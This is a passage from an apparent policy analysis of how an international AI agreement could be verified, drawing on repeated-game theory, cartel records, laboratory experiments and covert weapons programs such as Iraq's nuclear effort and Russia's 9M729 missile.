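The first sign of an undeclared cluster may come from one government's spies, and that government may keep it secret. Trigger strategies such as Green and Porter's may then fail, because they rely on every member seeing the same finding.

### Why a state might ignore its own evidence

Suppose A and B each receive one secret report a year on what the other is doing. Each report is wrong 1% of the time, and errors in the two reports are unrelated. Both states plan to use grim trigger, set off by a report that the other has defected. The payoffs are the same as in the first example (π = 2, g = 1, δ = 0.9).

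At the end of the first year, A receives a bad report. Under the plan, B had no reason to cheat that year, so A concludes that the report is wrong. B has probably received a good report on A and will comply next year. Racing would give A 3 for one year and almost nothing after B retaliates, while ignoring the report leaves A with prospects worth about 16.9, so A ignores it. B can work this out in advance and cheat in the first year without fear of punishment, so the plan fails.

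Better intelligence does not solve the problem. According to *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021), grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise the signals are. In this example, A would have to be about 93% sure that B was going to race next year before racing became the better choice. A real government might suspect B before it blamed its own analysts, but it would still need to be that sure.

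The problem is milder if both intelligence services watch the same sites and nearly always reach the same conclusion. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) shows, using the same payoffs as here, that grim trigger can fail even then. Suppose good reports arrive in 95% of years if both states comply, in 45% if one cheats and in 5% if both race. A receives a bad report and starts racing, 99% sure that B received one too. While A races, a good report is nine times as likely if B is still complying (45%) as if B is racing (5%). Two good reports in a row therefore raise the chance that B never saw anything wrong from 1% to about 45%. A would then rather comply again, so its threat to race forever is not credible.

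Mailath and Morris find that this difficulty affects most plans in which an early signal can influence behavior indefinitely, if the players' private evidence is varied enough. Plans that depend only on a fixed number of recent signals still work if the private signals are close enough to public. If A and B responded only to the last three years of reports, a disagreement about 2029 would stop mattering by 2033. Hörner and Olszewski (2006) prove in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* that players can still achieve essentially the same payoffs with such limited memory if the signals meet a statistical condition.

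Sugaya (2012) goes further and proves a folk theorem for private signals in general, even when players cannot communicate, provided each player can receive enough different signals. But the theorem applies to extremely patient players, and governments have the easier option of telling one another what they have seen.

### Comparing reports

Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998) constructs equilibria in which players voluntarily reveal their private signals. The difficulty is giving players a reason to report honestly. A would rather suppress a bad report on B if it would start a race that also hurts A, but would have a reason to invent a bad report if B had to compensate A.

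With a third member, the agreement can avoid both temptations. A's report on B could determine whether B gives some of its chips to C, so that A neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. Two states cannot do this. As Awaya and Krishna (2019) note in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, the early theorems on communication require conditions that only groups of three or more can satisfy.

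Awaya and Krishna show that two players can instead check their reports against each other. Suppose states A and B both monitor the black market for AI chips, and each concludes every year that supply is either tight or plentiful. Each conclusion is equally likely whether or not anyone cheats, so neither state can detect cheating from its own estimate alone. But the two estimates agree 95% of the time if both states comply, and only 60% of the time if one is secretly buying chips, because its purchases distort prices in some places and not in others.

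The two governments submit their estimates together, and a disagreement counts as a bad finding. This test has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 40%, so its likelihood ratio is 8. By the earlier formula, the states can get 1.86, compared with 2 under perfect evidence, provided δ is at least 0.61. Both governments have a reason to report honestly. If A found a tight market, B probably did too, so lying would raise the chance of disagreement from 5% to 95%. Even if A has cheated, an honest report leads to a disagreement 40% of the time, while a false report leads to one 60% of the time.

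This works only if cheating makes the estimates agree less often. If it made them agree more often, the treaty would have to treat agreement as a sign of cheating, and both states would then misreport their estimates to make them disagree. Awaya and Krishna give an example in which communication fails to help for this reason.

Reports also have to be simultaneous, because a state that hears the other's estimate first can copy it. Early models of communication assume simultaneous reporting, as Aoyagi (2005) notes, but real groups do not always report that way. In the citric acid cartel, one member collected the other firms' sales figures before adding its own. States could prevent copying by sending sealed reports to a treaty body. Even then, pooling their evidence would not remove the limit that Sugaya and Wolitzky derived from the quality of that evidence.

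### Knowing who defected

When evidence is public but noisy, cooperation depends heavily on whether the evidence helps identify who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the folk theorem still holds. The central condition is that deviations by different players produce different probabilities of public signals.

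Suppose three states have an agreement and use the inspectors from the earlier examples, who report a bad finding in 10% of years when all comply and in 60% when one cheats. Let π = 1, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. A bad finding that does not show who cheated forces all three to race, so each loses 0.1 a year to false alarms, as before, for a total of 0.3.

Now suppose the inspectors make a separate finding about each state, with the same error rates. After a bad finding, the state concerned gives chips worth 1 to the other two states, half to each. B gains 0.5 by cheating, but cheating also raises its expected transfer by 0.5, so a slightly larger transfer would deter it. Innocent states still give up chips because of mistaken findings, but each gives and receives an average of 0.1 a year. The errors therefore redistribute chips among the three states without reducing their total.

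Suppose B's cheating would mostly cause anomalies in electricity use, for example, while C's would mostly cause anomalies in chip shipments. Then, without any finding having to prove anyone's guilt, B could face a larger penalty after electricity anomalies and C after shipment anomalies.

Partial attribution can also be enough. Suppose chips disappear on a route through B and C, and A could not have taken them. If B and C both pay A, each still has a reason not to cheat, and nothing is wasted. A would profit from every false alarm, but it could return its average gain to B and C in a fixed yearly payment. The scheme fails if A can make chips disappear on that route, because A would be paid for doing so.

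Attribution removes the waste caused by false alarms, but the penalty is still limited because B can refuse to pay and let the agreement end. B would then lose 9 in this example. With these inspectors, no payment that B would accept can deter a temptation above 4.5. Even perfect attribution would not deter defection if a secret lead were worth 100 times the yearly value of the agreement.

### What declared compute has in common with lysine

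Members of an AI agreement would probably supply much of the evidence themselves, by declaring how much computing power they hold. Cartels have similarly relied on firms to report their own sales. In their 2007 model, Harrington and Skrzypacz showed that firms with excess sales should compensate the others, but they assumed the sales figures were accurate. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), they ask why firms would report their sales truthfully when reporting a higher figure means paying more.

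In the later model, each firm privately sets a price, learns its own sales and reports them. It then pays the other firms a fixed amount for every unit it reported. In a cartel of three with a charge of $10 a ton, a firm pays $10 for each ton it sells and receives $5 for each ton a rival sells. Taking a ton from a rival therefore costs the firm $15, which works like a tax on sales and removes the incentive to undercut.

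The charge gives firms a new reason to hide sales, since each hidden ton saves $10. To discourage this, the cartel makes its own collapse more likely when total reported sales are lower. It also makes collapse more likely when the total exceeds the highest possible demand, which discourages firms from exaggerating their sales to save the cartel. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium for patient firms if total demand does not vary too much. In one version of the model, where every level of demand in a range is equally likely, the highest level can be up to three times the lowest in a cartel of three firms, and up to twice the lowest with four.

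Real firms did not always report honestly. One lysine producer admitted giving the others misleading figures, and another hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, although Harrington and Skrzypacz judge the lysine agreement largely successful. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 set quotas by country. A country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it. The agreement did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay.

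Charging states for declared computing power above their allotments would create the same temptation to hide it. A state can show inspectors the chips it has declared but cannot prove that it has no others, just as a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but not that it made no other sales.

The problem would be much easier if everyone knew what the reports should add up to. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that if total demand is known, a false report makes the sum wrong. The firms would know that someone had lied, though not who, and punishing all of them could keep patient firms honest. For AI, this would require a complete count of the world's chips. The wide range in the MIRI post's guess about hidden chips shows how uncertain such a count would be.

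Chips also last longer than lysine. A lysine producer that keeps cheating has to hide new sales every month, and each month's total gives the other firms another chance to notice. A state that hid chips before the first declaration could leave them out of every later one without its declared total ever falling. Comparing declarations would therefore work better for newly produced chips than for those already in private hands when the agreement begins.

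### The cost of showing the evidence

A government with good intelligence on a covert program may not want to share it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that states often want to expose violations of international rules but hold back because disclosure could reveal how they obtained the evidence. A satellite image might show B how sharp A's cameras are, and a copied document might identify the person who copied it.

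The earlier model of detection at a constant rate shows how much losing a source could weaken deterrence. Suppose A's agent inside B's program would expose cheating at a rate of 0.3 a year and all other sources together at a rate of 0.1. With π = 1 and a discount rate of 10%, the agreement can deter temptations up to 4. If A reveals the agent to prove one violation, the limit falls to 1. But if A never acts on the agent's reports, the agent adds nothing to deterrence, and the limit is also 1.

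A could also make an accusation without revealing its evidence, but the other members would then be less willing to believe the accusation. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes how American presidents have repeatedly faced this choice.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers that state. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

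In one model, A proposes a settlement and B decides whether to arm in secret. B can open itself to monitoring or remain closed, which leaves A to rely on its own intelligence. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also help A in a war or an arms race.

A simplified version of their condition for a deal without inspections shows why states want more openness. It ignores discounting and the cost of a secret effort, and assumes the effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. If A has a 10% chance per period of detecting a failed effort, the deal holds as long as success would bring B no more than 1.9 times what A can offer it for complying. With a 50% chance of detection, the limit rises to 5.5 times. But if the inspections needed to reach 50% also gave A a good opportunity to attack, A might itself break the deal, and B would refuse the inspections.

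Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was militarily inferior. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which states could monitor through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and they accepted inspections only where the danger seemed small.

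Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War even though, on this account, it had nothing to hide. It believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it isn't cheating, and a treaty that treated refusal as proof of cheating would produce false alarms.

An AI inspection could reveal a data center's weak points or help a rival steal the models inside it. Plan A would go further and deliberately make data centers easy for a rival to disable. This could reassure the rival, but a government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to refuse. Inspection methods that reveal only whether a site is complying would ease the trade-off between verification and security, so they would be worth more to an agreement than their accuracy alone suggests.

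### What an inspectorate changes

An international inspectorate can turn private evidence into a public finding. If it confirms A's secret report and announces the result, every member knows that the others have seen the finding too. *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game* examines a case in which firms cannot collude because they observe one another too poorly. A paid monitor that collects private signals and sends a public message makes collusion possible, if monitoring is cheap enough. However, the monitor acts in its own interest when it chooses what precision to offer and at what price, and in the equilibria it prefers, more patient firms end up with lower payoffs.

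The inspectorate can also protect sources. A could tell the inspectors in confidence where to look, and they could then gather evidence they were free to publish. Carnegie and Carson find that after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, became better able to protect intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but critical to verification.

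Relying on intelligence from governments can make member states suspicious of an inspectorate. *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (Hibbs 2012) recounts that until after the Gulf War, the IAEA mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. The discovery of Iraq's weapons program pushed it to search for hidden activities using many kinds of information. Many member states did not follow the change, and Russia raised concerns about the new system. Members have some reason for suspicion, since states that supply intelligence also gain influence, according to Carnegie and Carson. A government will tend to report its rivals' violations and keep quiet about its friends', so an inspectorate that relies on such reports can be biased in which sites it visits, even if its findings at each site are accurate.

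Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. States inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases, so an independent inspectorate would be unusual in a treaty between only the United States and China. Almost half of the multilateral cases used inspectors from an institution. Andersson Sundén et al. argue that members find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

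The damage from political interference depends on its form. Suppose a bad finding from the same inspectors again leads to a general race. If B's rivals can secure a bad finding in one year out of five regardless of what B does, the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 28% and the detection rate from 60% to 68%. The yearly loss from false alarms rises from 0.1 to 0.35, because B suffers more often for things it did not do.

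If political pressure instead suppresses half of all bad findings at random, the rates fall to 5% and 30%. The likelihood ratio is still 6 and the loss is still 0.1, but the states now need a δ of 0.69 instead of 0.53. Fabricated findings therefore do more harm than random suppression. But suppression is rarely random, and if B has a protector that can block every finding against it, B can cheat without risking punishment.

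In a challenge inspection, one state demands a visit to a site in another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to request these inspections when the suspect had a great power as its patron. They propose that anomalies in the use of computing power should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Member states would still have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly, and the United States and China, as great powers themselves, could still refuse to let inspectors in.

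## Whether cartels and laboratory subjects behave as the models say

No AI agreement has yet provided a test of these models, but economists have tested them on the surviving weekly records of an 1880s railway cartel and on students playing for small sums in laboratories.

### A railway cartel with weekly records

The Joint Executive Committee was a railway cartel that controlled freight from Chicago to the American East Coast, most of it grain. It operated openly because cartels were legal until 1887. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced an official price every week and paid people to count each railway's wagons as they left Chicago. Members therefore knew how much grain each railway carried, but not whether a rival was secretly offering shippers discounts, which is the problem Stigler later described.

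*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used 328 weeks of records to test whether the cartel switched between collusion and price wars, as in Green and Porter's model. A low price does not prove a price war, because demand may have been weak or costs low. Demand for rail freight rose every winter, when ice closed the Great Lakes to the ships that carried grain more cheaply. Porter used this seasonal change to separate the effects of demand from those of the railways' pricing. The analysis allowed for one pricing rule during cooperation and another during price wars, and estimated which applied each week.

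Two pricing rules, one for cooperation and one for price wars, fit the records far better than a single rule. In an MIT lecture on the results, Ellison (2022) gives the average price as 28 cents per hundred pounds during cooperation and 16 cents during price wars. After allowing for demand and costs, cooperation raised the price by about 72%. The first war began when the price fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, and the cost of moving grain cannot have halved that quickly.

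Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used another source, an official report of 1893, to identify when the cartel departed from the recommended rate. It did so in 77 weeks, close to the 82 that Porter's method classified as price wars. The trade press had reported trouble in 125 weeks. Either the newspapers exaggerated, or they heard about secret discounts that never appeared in the official price.

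### Did the threat of a price war deter cheating?

The theory predicts that cartels switch between two prices, that price wars follow evidence that looks like cheating, and that fear of these wars prevents cheating. Ellison (1994) tested the last two predictions on the same railway records and found some support for the model. Ellison's estimates imply that a war broke out in about one cooperative week in 38 and lasted 14 weeks on average, which is not far from Green and Porter's own example.

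The evidence on what started the price wars is weaker. They were somewhat more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic, or after an unexpected change in total demand, but both effects were only marginally significant. Ellison estimated that they were also too small to deter secret price cuts, because a railway would have gained more from the extra traffic than it lost through the slightly higher risk of a war.

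Some railways probably cheated. In some weeks, demand was higher than expected at the official price, as it would be if shippers were paying less. Such cheating contradicts Green and Porter's model. Fink may have been too reluctant to start price wars, or may have used a better trigger that can't be identified from the surviving data. The records contain only 8 to 11 wars, too few to tell which.

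The two economists also disagree about how much restraint the cartel demanded. If prices fell to cost during the wars, Porter's estimates imply that the cooperative price was only about what three railways would have charged if each had chosen its output independently. Ellison's estimates imply a cooperative price close to what a monopolist would have charged. In Porter's earlier theory, a cartel with noisy evidence does better to set a price below the monopoly level. If Ellison is right, the railways demanded nearly full restraint but enforced it weakly, which would help to explain the cheating. A strict cap on AI development would have the same weakness if its inspectors were timid.

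Mariuzzo and Walsh used grain prices in Chicago and New York to measure unexpected shocks more directly. They find that unexpected changes in the New York grain price set off the unstable periods, while unusual shifts in the railways' market shares did not. This fits the idea that the cartel punished its members for events that were nobody's fault, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which bad news made the members quarrel.

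*The JEC Revisited* offers debt as another explanation for the railway cartel's breakdowns. The railways had borrowed heavily, whereas the express companies, whose cartel had no breakdowns in the same period, were all creditors. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect future profits, because it may not survive to collect them. But the comparison covers only two cartels, and they differed in more than their debts.

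### How long cartels last

In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow (2006) survey, cartels lasted about five years on average, though some collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Researchers have struggled to establish whether price wars mark the end of a cartel or keep it going. By 2013, the same two economists had concluded that cheating rarely destroys cartels, because the profits at stake give members a reason to find ways to limit it. New entrants to the market and disputes over how to adapt to changed conditions did more damage. For an AI agreement, the equivalents would be a state that never joined and a new training method that made the agreed cap obsolete.

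Levenstein and Suslow also find that cartels develop effective monitoring over time, as they learn about their competitors and customers. In successful cartels, executives often set policy and leave routine checking to lower-level managers. An AI inspectorate would also need time to learn, and its early mistakes could do more harm than a cartel's.

These findings have a serious selection problem, since most modern cartels are known only because an authority caught them or a member confessed. The samples leave out cartels that nobody discovered, which may have been the best run, and those that fell apart too quickly to leave evidence. These omissions bias the average length in opposite directions. A raid also ends a cartel that might otherwise have continued, so the recorded length can understate how long its members could have held one another to the agreement. The railway cartel is free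 of this bias because it had no need to hide.

### Noisier evidence in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows who cheated and how good the evidence was. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 students at Ohio State University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 25 points a round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. A lone defector earned 28 and the other player 15. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff, the cooperation payoff π was therefore 9 points, and the temptation g was 3 points, or one third of π. After every round, the game had a 10% chance of ending, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. When a game ended, the students started another with new partners.

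In most sessions, the students did not see each other's moves. They both saw a noisy number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the students achieved, excluding their early games. The middle column gives the most that self-interested players could achieve in an equilibrium that treats both alike.

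| What the players saw | Maximum in theory | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's exact move | 100% | 85% |
| A signal with a standard deviation of 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| A signal with a standard deviation of 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| A signal with a standard deviation of 14 | 0 | 47% |
| Nothing | 0 | 27% |
| The exact move, but with a new partner every round | 0 | 42% |

Cooperation fell with each increase in noise, as the theory predicts. But the students did worse than the theoretical maximum when the evidence was good and better when it was poor. With good evidence, some pairs failed to settle on cooperation even though it was an equilibrium, which the folk theorem allows. With poor evidence, many students cooperated even though they had no purely self-interested reason to.

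Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, found a similar effect with 288 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each pair stayed together for 33 rounds, with demand varying randomly between low, medium and high. Some students learned after each round what demand had been, so they could work out what their partner had done. The others saw only their own profit, and a poor result could mean either weak demand or a cheating partner. With one set of payoffs, both players colluded in 59% of rounds when they could identify cheating and in 31% when they could not. With a second set, which made cheating less attractive, the figures were 71% and 41%.

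Rojas also tested how a temporary rise in the temptation to cheat affects collusion. In a separate treatment with the first set of payoffs, students knew the coming round's demand before they chose. Both students in a pair colluded in 42% of high-demand rounds, when cheating was most profitable, compared with 52% of medium-demand rounds and 58% of low-demand rounds. Cooperation generally recovered once demand returned to normal. Cooperation between states might recover less easily after a temporary rise in the value of cheating, because the knowledge gained in a covert program would remain.

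Explaining false alarms after the event may also help. In an experiment summarized by Aoyagi and Fréchette, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) occasionally altered the payoffs that subjects saw. Subjects colluded less when nobody told them later which payoffs had been altered. An inspectorate that discovered the innocent cause of an anomaly would therefore have good reason to publish it, even after the parties had reacted.

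### Slower information and slower reactions

Few experiments vary delay on its own. Cason and Khan (1999) had subjects contribute to a shared fund and told them about one another's contributions either promptly or late. The information was accurate in both cases, and contributions did not differ significantly between the two. This is consistent with the lag formula, in which a short delay has little effect on patient players, but one experiment's failure to find a difference is weak support for it.

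Reaction speed had a large effect on cooperation in an experiment by Friedman and Oprea (2012), where players could see each other's moves. The median rate of cooperation was as high as 90% when players could change their moves almost continuously, but close to zero when they could change only once.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theory predicts that when evidence is noisy, very fast reactions also hurt cooperation. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested this with students at Tilburg University. Two players chose high or low output and saw only a noisy price. They had to keep each choice for one, two or three periods, depending on the treatment. Bigoni and colleagues set the payoffs so that self-interested players could sustain collusion only in the two-period treatment. In half the sessions, the players could chat for two minutes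 before each game.

| Periods before players could change output | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Periods of unbroken cooperation with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 3.1 |

Without chat, reaction time made no significant difference. With chat, unbroken cooperation lasted about twice as long in the two-period treatment as in the others, in line with the theory, although the difference from the one-period treatment was not significant in every analysis. Chat had a far larger effect than reaction time, roughly tripling cooperation, even in the treatments where no cooperative equilibrium existed.

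The messages suggest that many students understood the problem. Students who could react after every period discussed tolerating a bad price in 18.5% of their chats, the highest share of any treatment, compared with 4.8% in the slowest treatment. One wrote, "If you get a loss its the shock not me." Another proposed ignoring a single bad price but answering two in a row with three periods of high output before resuming cooperation. This plan combines Green and Porter's temporary price war with the idea of judging two findings together.

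### Do people forgive?

Forgiveness in these games can mean tolerating the first bad signal, or cooperating again after a punishment. Grim trigger allows neither.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied a game in which players sometimes made a move they had not chosen, up to one time in eight. At that rate, two players using grim trigger would stop cooperating after about four rounds on average, even though neither meant to defect. According to Bigoni and colleagues, the successful strategies in this experiment did not punish the first defection, and punished later ones only briefly before returning to cooperation.

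Aoyagi and Fréchette's students were forgiving too. Even when they could see their partner's exact move, they cooperated again 43% of the time right after being cheated. At all but one noise level, the rule that best described their play was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and defect otherwise, so one good signal was enough to end a punishment. In Levin's analysis, a similar plan was an equilibrium only for a narrow range of discount factors, so the students may have used a rule that a calculating opponent could exploit.

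*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared exact information with noisy public signals and noisy private ones. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three cases, even with private signals, which make cooperation difficult in theory. Their strategies were more lenient when the information was noisy, which reduced the damage from noise.

In Rojas's experiment, by contrast, permanent punishment explained students' behavior better than any temporary price war when they could not identify cheating. With the first set of payoffs, a model that assumed a permanent war after a low price correctly predicted in 72% of cases whether both players would collude, compared with 50% for a model that assumed a three-round war. With the second set, the figures were 62% and 51%. Bigoni and colleagues likewise found that, in their sessions without chat,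 students who had stopped cooperating did not resume when they saw a high price.

Rojas's design may have exaggerated the effect. Cooperation declined over the 33 rounds in every treatment, and a rule that ends cooperation permanently will fit any downward trend fairly well. Before playing, the students could also choose a message from a list that included a threat never to cooperate again after one defection. The gain from cheating may matter too, because trusting a partner again after a bad signal is riskier when that partner has more to gain. The gain was a third of the cooperation payoff in Aoyagi and Fréchette's 2009 experiment, equal to it in the Tilburg experiment, and about 0.6 or 1.3 times that payoff in Rojas's.

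### From students to governments

Practice brought students' behavior closer to the theory in these experiments. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's first games, average payoffs were almost the same at every noise level, and clear differences emerged only by the third game. By the last game, 85% of students opened with cooperation where it was an equilibrium, compared with 41% where it was not. A government entering an AI agreement would have no practice games. Its analysts could study the problem in advance, but these experiments do not show whether analysis can replace experience.

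The temptations were also small. The largest was about 1.3 times the cooperation payoff, whereas the earlier calculations considered secret leads worth 10 or 100 times the yearly value of an agreement. Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute the unexpectedly high cooperation in their least favorable treatments to payoffs they had chosen to encourage it. In other economists' experiments, which had less favorable payoffs, cooperation between players who kept changing partners fell to about 5% or almost to zero. The goodwill that helped students overcome poor evidence might therefore disappear when cheating offers a decisive advantage.

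The railways are a closer match in some respects. The agreement had three to five members, who employed a professional to run it and had large sums at stake. But they fought at least eight price wars in six years and returned to cooperation each time, whereas a successful covert program might leave the other states unable to restore cooperation.

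## How long secret programs stay hidden

The best evidence on how long a secret AI program might stay hidden comes from arms control. Several states have secretly developed weapons they had promised to give up, and historians know roughly when other governments found out.

### Four covert weapons programs

The table separates the detection lag from the response delay, which ends with the listed answers.

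| Program | Began | First suspected | Publicly established | Answered | Detection lag | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | Mid-1970s | 1992 | Private protest in 1990, agreement on visits in 1992 | 14 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons | About 1982 | 1980s | 1991 | Dismantling from 1991 | 9 years | Months |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | Suspension in late 2003, UN sanctions in December 2006 | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
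| Russia's 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | By 2013 | 2014 | US decision in October 2018 to leave the treaty | About 8 years | 5 years |

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, while expanding a secret program behind a civilian front organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. US officials voiced suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Strong evidence came only in 1989, when the director of one of the program's institutes defected to Britain.

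Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear complex at Tuwaitha, but they checked only declared material, and some of the secret work went on elsewhere at the site. Other governments suspected a weapons effort but badly underestimated it. They learned its extent only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, lost the Gulf War and been forced to accept inspectors with much wider powers. If Iraq had stayed out of Kuwait, the program's extent would probably have stayed hidden for longer than nine years.

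An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, and IAEA officials visited it in February 2003. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant because no nuclear material had arrived there. How long the program stayed hidden depends on what counts as its start. Iran had been working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since 1985, about 17 years before the plant was revealed.

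Russia's missile broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*, dates the first tests to the late 2000s. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains how Russia disguised them. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or submarines. Russia tested the missile at long range under this exception, then fired it over a permitted distance from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but the two together let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

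American officials began raising the matter with Russia in 2013. A treaty commission met in 2016 without progress, and Washington published the missile's name only in late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* reports that Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile by the end of 2018. President Trump had by then decided to withdraw from the treaty, and Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* quotes Coats as seeing no sign that Russia would return to compliance.

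The detection lag and the response delay for this missile add up to about 13 years. With a delay that long, the earlier formula implies that even a government with a discount rate of 5% would be deterred only if the temptation g was below about 1.1 times the treaty's yearly value. Better sensors could have removed at most eight of the 13 years. The eventual response, ending the treaty, punishes only a state that still values the treaty, and Russia had hinted for years that it wanted out.

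The four programs ran for about 33 years in total before other governments had usable evidence, which works out to a 12% chance of detection per year. That figure is probably too high for covert programs in general, because those that nobody found are missing from the record. Suppose the true chance is 10% a year, so that the average lag is ten years. Fifteen years after a group of such programs began, outsiders would know of 78% of them, and the average lag of the known ones would be only 5.7 years. The choice of cases also creates a bias in the other direction, since these four are famous partly because they embarrassed intelligence services, and programs caught within months attract less attention.

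### Earthquakes, tunnels and Iraq in 2003

Monitoring can also cast suspicion on an innocent state. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismological findings. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

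The number of earthquakes mattered because even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms when there are many events to judge. If 70 earthquakes a year on Soviet territory resembled nuclear tests and seismologists misjudged only 1% of them, they would raise at least one false alarm in about half of all years.

Inspections could settle some of these cases. If one of 70 ambiguous events was a secret test and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, three visits would give them a 4% chance of reaching it, and seven visits a 10% chance. If five of the 70 were secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be about 20% and 42%. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. Even so, Washington's figure of seven visits, rather than three, would have roughly doubled the risk to a cheat while leaving a single test fairly safe.

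The doubt also helped people who opposed a ban for other reasons. A large underground cavity muffles an explosion. Daley says opponents assumed that a cheat could easily build one, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with critics citing every conceivable way to hide a training run as proof that no agreement can work.

The most damaging false alarm concerned Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. UN inspectors returned in November and found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. After a long search following the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

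In this case, the public signal from inspectors was more accurate than the private signals from intelligence services. One reason is that the intelligence reports were not independent, since analysts interpreted all of them, including those about aluminum tubes that Iraq was using for rockets, on the assumption that the weapons existed. Another reason is that the agencies had missed a real program in the failure of 1991, so they were more willing to believe in the next one. This raised both the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm.

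A false alarm about North Korea did much less harm. In 1998 American officials feared that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri was a secret nuclear facility. They negotiated a visit, and in May 1999 a team found empty tunnels. The evidence was no better than in many other false alarms, but the United States responded first with an inspection.

These cases do not yield a false alarm rate, because nobody has counted all the suspicions that officials quietly dropped. They suggest that p depends heavily on what follows a bad signal. A system can tolerate frequent errors if it responds by sending inspectors, but not if a bad signal leads straight to war or a renewed race.

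### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion.

| Declared material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
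| Fresh compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For a significant quantity of material, about enough for one bomb, the goals lead to inspections roughly every month, three months or year, with the most dangerous material inspected most often. But the goal for that material is the hardest to reconcile with its conversion time, because a state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could have finished bomb parts before the next one.

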